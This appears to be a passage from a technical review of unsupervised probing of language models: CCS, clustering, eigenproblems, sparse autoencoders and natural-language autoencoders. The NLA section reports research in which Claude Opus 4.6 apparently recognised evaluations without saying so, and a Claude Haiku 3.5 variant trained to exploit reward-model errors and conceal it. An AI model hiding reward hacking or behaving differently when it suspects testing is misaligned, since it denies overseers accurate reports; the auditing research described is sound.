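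A third experiment removes this ambiguity because Alice never gives her opinion of the final example. The task is to identify the topic of a text. In earlier examples, Alice answers correctly except when the topic is a company, which she gets wrong because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS runs, which differed only in their starting point, gave Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies but remained accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means remained accurate on both.

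In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) had already reported that CCS and Azaria and Mitchell's (2023) supervised method "fail to generalize in very basic ways". They tested a Llama model with 30 billion parameters, according to a short version of the paper, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. Farquhar and colleagues say that Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS sometimes learns features uncorrelated with truth. Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that even if language models have beliefs, these methods are unlikely to succeed, because consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has found those beliefs.

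### Removing distractors by clustering

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains the "Banana" result by noting that a network may also encode combinations of features, which do not cancel when CCS takes the difference between the two texts in a pair. The result is surprising at first because both texts contain the same word, and anything their activations share should cancel.

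Suppose L is +1 if the text's label is "positive" and −1 if it is "negative", and W is +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". If the network has a direction for the product L × W, its values are +1 for x⁺ and −1 for x⁻ in a "Banana" pair, and the reverse in a "Shed" pair. These opposite values satisfy the consistency rule. Subtracting the group means does not remove this direction, because the product averages zero over the x⁺ texts. Truth has the same form in this task, since it is the product of L and the review's actual sentiment.

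Laurito and colleagues remove such distractors before fitting the probe:

1. They average the two activations in each pair, which cancels L and L × W but keeps the shared word W.
2. They cluster these averages with an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. Within each cluster, they subtract the mean and rescale, separately for the x⁺ and x⁻ texts.

In the "Banana" cluster, L × W is +1 for every x⁺ text, so subtracting the mean removes it. Truth varies within the cluster, so it remains after the subtraction. The table gives their results on film reviews with Mistral-7B.

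| Distraction | Probe | Ordinary normalisation (%) | Cluster normalisation (%) | Supervised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | Top principal component | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's opinion | Top principal component | 68 | 69 | 85 |

The gains are large in three of the four cases. Laurito and colleagues also found that distractions generally had weaker effects than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, and they could not reproduce the result with the anti-capitalist Alice on any of the three models they tried.

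The method assumes that the average of a pair carries no information about truth, which Laurito and colleagues list as a possible limitation. This assumption could fail on the task they used, because both texts in a pair contain the same review and their average may well encode the review's sentiment. If the clusters followed sentiment, "positive" would be the true ending for every review in one cluster, and subtracting the cluster's mean would also remove the information about truth. The gains suggest that this did not happen here, but a researcher without labels would have trouble telling whether it had.

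Laurito and colleagues say that their method does not separate a model's own knowledge from the knowledge it attributes to a simulated character. In a related test, they asked Mistral-7B to judge a set of claims under three prompts. The default prompt asked whether each claim was true, the second added instructions to read the claim literally and avoid common myths, and the third attributed those instructions to a Professor Smith. CCS scored 66, 73 and 76 per cent respectively, and 65, 74 and 76 per cent with cluster normalisation.

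They conclude that the prompts change the quality of the knowledge feature itself. But supervised regression scored 81 per cent under all three prompts, so the activations may instead have encoded truth equally well each time, with the wording changing only how prominent that encoding was.

### What the losses actually reward

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each loss in turn, using Llama-2-7b. On film reviews, accuracy was 87 per cent with both losses, 81 with the confidence loss alone and 60 with the consistency loss alone. On a data set of comparisons, the figures were 100, 100 and 66. The consistency loss, which gives the method its name, seems to matter less than the confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues added to prevent answers of 0.5.

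Schouten and Bloem argue that the confidence loss helps mainly by pulling θ towards directions of high variance, rather than by preventing such answers. When they ruled out those answers in another way, by fixing the length of θ and excluding directions along which the training activations don't vary, the consistency loss alone still averaged only 58 to 74 per cent across five data sets. The confidence loss is small when θ · φ̃ is far from zero, and if θ has a fixed length, this requires a direction along which the activations vary widely. On film reviews, the directions found with the confidence loss alone had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first principal component.

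A short calculation by Laurito and colleagues helps explain why PCA on the differences works about as well as CCS. Let a = θ · φ̃(x⁺) and b = θ · φ̃(x⁻). PCA looks for the direction with the largest average of

(a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab

The terms a² and b² grow as the activations move away from zero, which the confidence loss requires. The term −2ab is positive when a and b have opposite signs, which the consistency loss requires. PCA therefore favors both properties without an explicit rule about negation.

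Fry and colleagues tried to improve the balance with a loss that penalises the average of (a + b)² and rewards the average of (a − b)², with an adjustable weight between the two terms. Probes trained with this loss reached 75.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.1 per cent for CCS. However, the researchers chose the weight using labels, so part of the gain may come from supervision.

Schouten and Bloem argue that consistency should be relative. A small value of a + b means little along a direction where a and b are both close to zero anyway. They therefore compare the variation of the sums with that of the individual activations. If C is a matrix with one row for each sum φ̃(x⁺) + φ̃(x⁻), and X is a matrix with one row for each activation, they solve

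(CᵀC − XᵀX) n = λn

This is an eigenproblem, so it has an exact solution and needs no random starting point. For a direction n of length one, the eigenvalue λ is the sum over all pairs of (a + b)² − a² − b², which equals 2ab. The best direction has the most negative λ, where the two activations in a pair oppose each other most strongly. This keeps the part of the PCA objective that rewards opposition and drops the part that rewards variance alone, but λ still depends on the size of a and b.

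A second version divides the sum of (a + b)² by the sum of a² + b². The ratio is 0 if the activations in every pair are exactly opposite and 2 if they are identical, whatever their size. The two versions gave similar accuracy on most data sets.

The table shows results for Llama-2-7b, with activations taken at the answer word. CCS ran from 30 random starting points. The last column gives results for the first eigenproblem.

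| Data set | CCS, lowest (%) | CCS, median (%) | CCS, highest (%) | Top principal component (%) | Eigenproblem (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cities and their countries | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 86 | 87 | 88 | 87 | 87 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 49 | 86 | 90 | 77 | 82 |
| Cause and effect (COPA) | 51 | 55 | 68 | 54 | 53 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 46 | 50 | 61 | 49 | 50 |

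Here the eigenproblem has no clear advantage over PCA except on SNLI, but it does much better at the full stop after the answer. There, on comparisons, cities and Amazon reviews, the top principal component scored 56, 51 and 53 per cent, while the eigenproblem scored 93, 99 and 93, and CCS did almost as well. Truth was still prominent, but as the second or fourth component instead of the first. This is good evidence that consistency can add to what variance provides. Farquhar and colleagues' suggestion that consistency adds very little seems right only where truth already dominates the differences.

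### When another feature comes first

The eigenproblem also returns a list of directions, ranked by how strongly the two activations in a pair oppose each other along them. On Amazon reviews, the first direction stands out from the rest, as expected if the pairs differ in one feature. On SNLI, the opposition is spread over several directions, and CCS results vary greatly with the starting point.

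Each COPA item describes an event and offers two possible causes or effects. Two directions stand out on this dataset. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme values along the first direction and found that it tracked sentiment. For example, the options for "A man cut in front of me in the long line" are "I confronted him" and "I smiled at him", so the two texts in this pair differ in how pleasant the chosen answer is as well as in whether it makes sense.

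The second direction predicts the correct answer with 70 per cent accuracy, compared with 53 for the first and 68 for the best of the 30 CCS runs. So the failure on COPA can't be explained simply by Llama-2-7b not encoding the answer. The same may be true of RTE, where the second principal component scores 68 per cent and the first only 49. But Schouten and Bloem needed labels to find out that the second direction was useful. A researcher without labels would have two directions that satisfy the rule and would have to work out what each means, much as they would with a cluster.

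Negation creates a similar problem. Schouten and Bloem took statements about which country a city is in and made four versions of each, with the correct or an incorrect country and with or without "not". Their method found three directions at right angles to each other. The first separates true statements from false ones, the second separates statements by whether they would be true without "not", and the third separates statements with "not" from those without it. The first two make the same predictions on statements without "not", so a probe's accuracy on those statements cannot show which of the two it has found. A probe that followed the second would misclassify every negated statement.

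### Separating activations and moving them

The direction that best separates the activations of true and false statements may not be the direction along which an activation must move for the model to treat a statement as having the opposite truth value. Schouten and Bloem distinguish these two directions as n and t, respectively.

An invented example with two dimensions shows how t and n can differ. Suppose true statements have the activation (s + 1, s) and false ones (s − 1, s), where s measures some other feature, such as topic. Changing a false statement to a true one adds 2 to the first number, so t is (1, 0). But the first number alone does not separate the classes, because it is 1 for a true statement with s = 0 and 2 for a false one with s = 3. Subtracting the second number from the first always gives 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, so n is (1, −1).

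Moving a false activation along n until the probe classifies it as true takes it from (s − 1, s) to (s, s − 1). This is the activation of a true statement with topic value s − 1, so the move has also changed the topic value from s to s − 1. The directions n and t coincide only if the topic direction is at right angles to t.

CCS looks for a separating direction, because its losses concern which side of zero each activation falls on. Researchers who steer a model need a moving direction. Schouten and Bloem hoped to find the two directions, n and t, by solving two eigenproblems, one for the sums of the pairs and one for their differences. But the two problems have the same solutions in reverse order, so their method forces n and t to be equal. They leave the search for separate directions to future work.

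### Whether more rules would single out truth

Researchers could add further requirements. For example, one 2024 method that Schouten and Bloem describe also requires the same answer when the question is paraphrased. This would probably exclude features like "Banana" and "Shed". Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would be enough, because representing what other people believe helps a model predict human text. The beliefs of a political group or a famous person are roughly as consistent as the truth and just as stable under paraphrasing.

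Burns has replied to this kind of objection that there may be only a few such features, so researchers could list them all and then identify the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues think there are many, because predicting internet text requires representing the views of many groups and people. No experiment described here has counted them. Even if the list were short, researchers would still have to work out which feature is the model's own knowledge, and they could not do this using the rules that produced the list.

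*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) uses CCS as one of several existing methods, with the same contrast pairs and mean subtraction as in 2022. It takes activations from the layer where CCS performs best on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and notes that fully unsupervised methods still need some way to decide which sign means "true". CCS can fit a probe without labels by using consistency, but features other than truth can also satisfy the consistency requirement, so researchers need further evidence to identify what the probe has found.

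## Autoencoders trained to reconstruct activations

CCS searches for a single direction that follows a rule about truth. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns tens of thousands of directions, and is trained only so that a few of them, added together, approximate each activation. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) classes SAEs as unsupervised probes, whose features researchers have to interpret afterwards. Many of the features look meaningful and score highly on standard tests. But SAEs trained on networks with random weights often score about as well, so a high score alone does not show that the network learned the features.

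### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are based on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, and the directions can overlap with little interference because only a few features are active at a time. Barez and colleagues trace the method to decades of research on sparse coding, and note that by mid-2024 it could extract features from models with billions of parameters.

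The encoder turns an activation h into a code z, a long list of numbers that are mostly zero:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder multiplies each number in the code by a direction d_j and adds up the results:

ĥ = Σ z_j d_j + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights, the directions and the constants to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_j

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises large codes, with strength λ. Researchers call the set of directions a dictionary, and often give it 16 to 64 times as many directions as an activation has dimensions.

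In an invented example, activations have two dimensions, the dictionary has three directions and λ is 0.4. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and subtracts 0.2, and b_dec is zero. The activation h = (2, 1) gives this code:

| Feature | Direction | Dot product | After subtracting 0.2 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
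| 3 | (−0.6, −0.8) | −2.0 | −2.2 | 0 |

The decoder returns 1.8 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1) = (1.8, 0.8). The reconstruction error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 and the penalty is 0.4 × 2.6 = 1.04, for a total of 1.12. The code (2, 1, 0) would reconstruct the activation perfectly, but its total is 1.20, so the penalty leads the SAE to understate both features slightly. The code (2.6, 1.8, 1) also reconstructs it perfectly, but its total is 2.16. With more directions than dimensions, infinitely many codes can fit an activation exactly, and the SAE relies on the assumption that the right one is sparse.

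A researcher or another language model names a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. A feature that responds most strongly to "horse", "cats" and "dogs" might be named "animals", and one that responds most strongly to "cats", "tables" and "ideas" might be named "plural nouns". An activation for "cats" then has both features, to different degrees.

Clustering can't represent this overlap. K-means minimises the same squared error, but it replaces each activation with a single cluster centre, so it resembles an autoencoder with one active feature of fixed strength. "Cats" would have to go in the animal cluster, the plural cluster, or a separate cluster for plural animals. K-means needs 100 clusters to cover every combination of ten meanings and ten grammatical forms, while an SAE needs only 20 features.

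Many newer SAEs replace the penalty with a direct limit on the number of active features (L0). A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values in each code. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of activations, so some activations can have more active features than others. JumpReLU learns the threshold above which a feature counts as active.

### SAEs on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the untrained-model baseline to SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

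- the ordinary trained model
- a model with all its weights redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained word embeddings left in place
- the model's original weights from before any training
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word had a different embedding every time it occurred

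Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama-3.1-70B wrote an explanation of each feature from passages that activated it. It then read other passages with some tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether those tokens activated the feature.

On the largest Pythia model, the interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Measures of reconstruction quality were also broadly similar for the two versions. The smallest models showed a clearer gap in interpretability, which agrees with earlier work in which trained and random single-layer networks could be told apart. Redrawn weights gave results closer to the trained model's than the starting weights did, perhaps because redrawing preserved the scale of the weights. A comparison with the starting weights alone would have made training look more important.

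Heap and colleagues then measured how many different tokens activate a feature. They added up the feature's activation on each token across its top examples and computed the entropy of these totals. A feature that responds only to "London" has zero entropy, while one that responds equally to eight different tokens has three bits. In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random versions it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way, so their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

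This helps explain the similar scores. An explanation such as "the word London" predicts a single-token feature's activations very well, so the feature gets a high interpretability score even though it shows only which word is present. The test gives high scores to features that are easy to describe, and these often need no training. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that entropy is only a rough measure of how abstract a feature is. Entropy was also high for the control, whose inputs had no consistent meaning.

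Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why SAEs find interpretable features in random networks. The input text may already contain many sparse features that a random network preserves, or the network may itself make the activations sparser. They support both explanations with toy models but do not determine which is right. They also cite a 2024 study of board games, however, in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They note that a rare word often corresponds to a distinct concept, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare. Interpretable features may therefore be easier to find in a random network when the data is text than when it is chess games.

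### Testing SAEs against a known answer

Researchers don't know the true features of a language model, so they can't directly check whether an SAE has found them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore built artificial activations from features they chose themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with a dictionary of 3,200 directions and a target of 20 active features, so the settings matched the data.

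Korznikov and colleagues measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average. When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (the last of these learn features in a hierarchy) explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any direction in the dictionary. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features, so the task was possible. They suggest that TopK's strict limit on each code allowed fewer other solutions.

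In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four SAEs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common.

The choice of frequencies explains much of this. Korznikov and colleagues spread the features' probabilities of being active evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about three in a million to about six in a hundred. That range implies that the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all activity, and the rarer half for less than 1 per cent. An SAE can therefore miss the rarer half of the true features and lose almost nothing in reconstruction. Missing the rarest features is understandable, since an SAE has few examples to learn from, but a researcher looking for a rare behaviour in a real model may need those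 features.

The artificial features also occur independently, unlike features of real text. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make the task harder. More broadly, they argue that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the right features, which mathematicians already knew from the theory of sparse coding. Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result for disentanglement.

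### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues next turned to real language models. Heap and colleagues had randomised the network and trained the whole SAE. Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE, in three ways:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, and only the encoder learns when to use them.
- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
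- The frozen encoder keeps random weights, so chance largely determines which inputs activate each feature. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

If the standard tests measure whether an SAE has learned meaningful features, fully trained SAEs should easily beat all three. The main experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2,304 numbers in each activation. Each SAE had a dictionary of 73,728 directions and trained on 500 million tokens of web text.

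In the main results, the random baselines scored 0.79 on reconstruction (fully trained SAEs scored 0.85), 0.87 on interpretability (0.90 for SAEs), 0.69 on probing (0.72) and 0.73 on causal editing (0.72). Causal editing replaces part of one city's code with part of another's and tests whether the model changes one fact about the city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language.

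These figures don't show the large differences between the baselines. The table gives explained variance for JumpReLU SAEs with 160 active features, but editing scores for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 or more active features.

| SAE | Explained variance | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |

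Only the soft-frozen decoder comes close to full training on these two tests, and it can learn a good deal about the activations while staying within its limit. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point and still have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The decoder's success therefore shows that imprecise directions can do well on these tests, not that random directions do just as well.

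To test interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described each feature from up to 15 top examples and predicted which of 100 other passages would activate it. Accuracy averaged 0.90 for the fully trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With the frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of features scored above 0.7. Some of those still looked meaningful, with descriptions such as "terms related to measurements and quantities", so a few such examples in a paper would be poor evidence that an SAE had worked.

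### SAE features as inputs to a supervised probe

The probing test uses labels. For each concept, such as a person's profession or the topic of a news story, the researcher finds the feature whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, then trains a linear probe on that feature alone. With 225 active features, the SAE with a frozen decoder and the fully trained BatchTopK SAE both reached an accuracy of 0.70, and the SAE with a frozen encoder reached 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

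The frozen decoder's result is less surprising than it looks, because the probe reads only the code, and the encoder that produces the code was still trained. The frozen encoder's result is harder for defenders of the test to explain. Its features are nearly random projections of the activation, but there are 73,728 of them. If the activation encodes a person's profession at all, some of those projections will correlate with it, and the probe uses the labels to pick the best one. That choice uses at most about 16 bits of information from the labels, which is too little to memorise a data set but enough to make an arbitrary feature look like a detector for profession.

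This comparison between SAEs does not test whether a probe on SAE features beats an ordinary probe on the whole activation. The evidence on the usefulness of SAE features is also discouraging. Korznikov and colleagues list *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a sparse probing study by Kantamneni, Engels and others, among the papers that found SAEs generalise poorly across tasks.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, question whether an SAE reveals anything beyond its training data. They compare an SAE to a "lossy database" of activations and the texts that produced them, and build a lossless one as an alternative. It stores 26 million activations from Gemma-2-9B, each with its surrounding text. A language-model agent receives a new activation without its text, retrieves the most similar stored activations, and looks for a common theme in their texts. It then averages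 the relevant activations to get a direction for that theme, removes that direction from the new activation, and searches again.

Balasubramanian and Feizi asked the agent for the five main concepts in averaged activations from Wikipedia passages and summaries of US bills. As scored by a language model, the agent covered the content of the passages about 1.9 times as well as a large public SAE. The agent had an advantage, however, because its original database contained few legal texts and it did well on the bills only after Balasubramanian and Feizi added some. They regard this flexibility as a strength of retrieval, but they did not adapt the SAE to legal text. The judge also compared the concepts with the passage or with human notes on it, so the test rewards a good description of the text, whether or not the network represents those concepts separately.

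### Ways to strengthen the evidence

Neither group of critics concludes that SAEs are useless. Heap and colleagues say that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but that average scores don't identify them. Korznikov and colleagues criticize the tests, and offer the frozen SAEs as a minimum standard for new designs. If an SAE clearly outperformed all three, that would be better evidence that it had learned its features. It should also do better on a trained network than on a random one, since the two comparisons test different things.

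Measures like token entropy could help researchers focus on features that a random network lacks. For example, a feature that responds to many different expressions of kindness is harder to explain by word identity than one that responds only to the word "kind". A researcher could match features from trained and random networks for entropy before comparing their interpretability scores, so that single-token features don't dominate the average.

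Better SAE designs may also help, but newer designs do not reliably recover more features. In the artificial data, TopK beat two newer methods, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. The Matryoshka SAE did find more features of medium frequency, but missed some of the most common ones. Other researchers have changed the training objective, for example by making the SAE preserve the network's output.

### Autoencoders that use words

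SAE features are numbers that someone has to name afterwards, whereas a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) encodes an activation as a written description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and applied it to Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. A second model, the reconstructor, estimates the original activation from the description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation.

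Training has two stages:

1. In the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes summaries of them. The verbaliser learns to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.
2. In the main stage, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation. Reinforcement learning makes a description more likely if the reconstructor gets close to the activation from it, while the reconstructor continues to learn from the new descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from its earlier way of writing.

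After the warm start, the autoencoder typically explains 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in activations, and the main stage raises this to 60 to 80 per cent. The warm start is supervised, although the main stage uses no labels. A summary may mention a text's genre, tone, topic and likely next words, so the verbaliser learns from labels for all of these, even though nobody listed these properties. Claude Opus 4.5 was also asked what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of the snippet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

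The warm start was needed because, without it, some early runs degenerated into garbled text while reconstruction continued to improve. Any text the second model can decode satisfies the reconstruction objective, so the objective alone does not produce readable English.

The verbaliser has a language model's general knowledge and may use it to add details that the activation does not contain. With a probe this powerful, that is a bigger worry than memorised labels. For example, an NLA described a text about Korean historical records as referring to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the text never mentioned. The activation may have encoded something like "records of the Joseon dynasty", and the verbaliser may have supplied a plausible title. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the possibility of such inference the most worrying objection to the method. In its introduction to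 NLAs for general readers, Anthropic also acknowledges that nobody can check an explanation directly, because nobody knows what the activation encodes.

### Does a description come from the activation?

To test whether good reconstruction depended on a private code between the two models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. Deleting a true claim about the text hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were false. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than those about specific details, and claims were also more reliable when they recurred in descriptions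 of neighbouring tokens.

Claims about the text can be checked, but researchers most want claims about what the model is "thinking", which are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised when it was being tested, sampling 50 tokens from each transcript. Descriptions mentioned a test in more than 5 per cent of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced this suspicion. Descriptions also mentioned a test in 4 per cent of ordinary coding sessions. Rewriting the test questions to look more realistic tended to lower the rate.

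These results are consistent with either the model or the verbaliser recognising the tests. An activation from an exam question presumably encodes that the text resembles an exam question, and the verbaliser could conclude that the text is part of an evaluation. More realistic wording would lower the rate in either case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbaliser given a single activation is less able to draw its own conclusions than a model given the whole text, but they describe this as speculation.

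Some of an NLA's output may also come from knowledge in the verbaliser's weights. Anthropic's researchers studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of errors in reward models, the models that score answers during training. It had also learned to exploit those errors and conceal that it was doing so. An NLA trained on unrelated text sometimes named the Oxford study, but its verbaliser had started as a copy of the altered model, so it already had that knowledge in its weights. The result shows that the NLA is useful for auditing, but not that a particular activation encoded the study. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual errors but not the general idea of reward-model bias, which suggests that the activation at least influenced which knowledge appeared in the output.

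Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, include several tests that help separate these possibilities. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Two of their tests use information that the text itself does not supply:

- In the secret-word test, they used 20 versions of Qwen3-8B, each trained to keep a particular word secret. The verbaliser started from the ordinary Qwen3-8B, so its weights did not contain the secret. It described the activation at the start of the model's answer, and a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had three guesses at the word.
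- In the injected-concept test, they added a direction for one of 57 concepts to the activations at layer 12 while the model read unrelated documents. They then checked whether the verbaliser's description mentioned the concept.

Performance on both tests kept improving for most of training, so the descriptions contain some information that the verbaliser could have obtained only from the activation. Other statements in them may still be unreliable, especially since an injected concept may be much stronger than naturally occurring features.

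A third test compares the descriptions with the text itself. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay writer, after removing documents that gave the answer away. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen was more accurate from NLA descriptions than from the original text. Qwen is equivalent to the model the verbaliser was trained from, so this result suggests that the activations contain knowledge the model doesn't normally report.

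However, the verbaliser had also learned from summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a larger Claude model was far better than Qwen at answering such questions from the text. This warm start may have taught the verbaliser to put clues about period or nationality into words. It can't explain the whole result, because further training without labels brought large gains in the first 100 steps, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the final inference was already in the activation.

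In another test, Qwen answers a multiple-choice question in which a symbol marks the wrong option, after 30 questions in which the same symbol marked the right one. A judge uses the NLA's description to decide whether the hint caused Qwen's error, or whether Qwen would have given the same wrong answer without it. A description of the text isn't enough to decide this, because the misleading hint is present in both cases. Scores did not improve after the first 100 steps, and changes to the NLA's design made little difference. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

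An NLA can also reconstruct an activation by quoting the text instead of explaining the activation. One NLA received activations from 12 consecutive tokens and had to reconstruct the last. Its longest exact quotation from the text averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. It explained about 80 per cent of the variance, but a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text explained 64 per cent. Copying the end of the text could therefore have achieved most of its score. The standard NLA quotes much less, but the result shows why explained variance should be compared with a plain-text baseline as well as a constant guess.

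Training for reconstruction also favors some kinds of information over others. As training continued, the NLAs became worse at identifying a book's period and at naming a plausible method for a mathematics problem, although reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that these details contributed too little to reconstruction to be included in a limited description.

A short final stage of training, added to reduce false claims, used a language model to reward accurate statements about the text and penalise inaccurate ones. Accuracy improved substantially, but the NLA became less likely to report injected concepts. The reward is a form of supervision that can check claims only against the text or its likely continuations. An injected concept appears in neither unless it changes what the model writes next. Training a verbaliser to be accurate about the text may therefore make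 it less informative about the activation.

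## Why discovered structure need not be structure the model uses

What a network does with the features at one layer depends on later layers, which a probe does not examine, whether or not it uses labels. An autoencoder could therefore reconstruct every activation at a layer perfectly, using features that training created and researchers named correctly, without showing what the network does with them.

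### Two networks with the same activations

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, divides a network in two at the layer under study. The upstream part turns an input into an activation, and the downstream part turns the activation into an output. Two networks with the same upstream part but different downstream parts produce the same activation for every input, so any probe of that layer, run with the same settings and random seed, returns the same result for both. If a property affects only one network's output, the probe's result can't show which one.

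In an invented example, each text's activation consists of two numbers, one for topic and one for sentiment. The topic number is +3 for sport and −3 for politics, and the sentiment number is +1 for positive texts and −1 for negative ones. All four combinations are equally common. K-means with two clusters splits the texts by topic, because that split gives an average squared distance of 1 from the cluster centres, while a split by sentiment gives 9. The first principal component also lies along the topic axis, which accounts for 90 per cent of the variance.

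The table shows three possible downstream parts and how much the output changes when a researcher flips the sign of one number.

| Output | Change from flipping topic | Change from flipping sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × sentiment number | 0 | 10 |
| 5 × topic number | 30 | 0 |
| Topic number + 3 × sentiment number | 6 | 6 |

The clusters and components are identical in all three cases. In the first network, topic is the most prominent structure in the layer but has no effect on the output. In the third, topic and sentiment affect the output equally, although topic has nine times the variance.

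Fitting without labels and comparing with an untrained model don't help here, because all three networks could share the same trained upstream part.

### Whether more layers or the weights would settle it

One objection is that the probe uses too little information, since a researcher who also records the output can easily tell the three networks apart. For example, the first network outputs 5 for every positive text and −5 for every negative one, whatever the topic.

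This works only because all four combinations occur. Suppose every sports text in the collection is positive and every political text is negative. Then a network that multiplies the topic number by 5 and one that multiplies the sentiment number by 15 both give outputs of 15 and −15. The two networks have the same values at every layer on every text, yet flipping only the topic number changes the output by 30 in the first and by 0 in the second.

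Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, also use topic and sentiment to illustrate the problem. Testing whether the two vary independently requires cases in which one changes and the other stays the same. They compare this to having two iron filings that look and weigh the same, only one of which is magnetised. Only a magnet reveals the difference.

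More varied texts would separate topic from sentiment, but not two exact copies of the sentiment number in the same layer. The copies are equal on every possible text, so if later layers use only one, no recording of activations can show which.

Finding topic in every layer would not be strong evidence that the model uses it, either. In most current language models, each layer adds its results to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) likens this stream to an addressable memory. Information can therefore reach the final layer simply because no earlier layer has removed it.

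The objection is correct that the network's weights contain the answer in principle, because they determine what the output would be after any change to an activation. In the invented example, reading the weights is enough, since a weight of zero on the topic number means that the topic has no effect. But a language model's later layers are a long series of nonlinear steps, and nobody can see a property's effect by reading their weights. Millière and Buckner similarly argue that a complete mathematical description of a language model would not, on its own, explain its behaviour in specific contexts. In practice, the simplest way to get the answer from the weights is to change the activation and run the later layers, which is an intervention and requires more than a probe.

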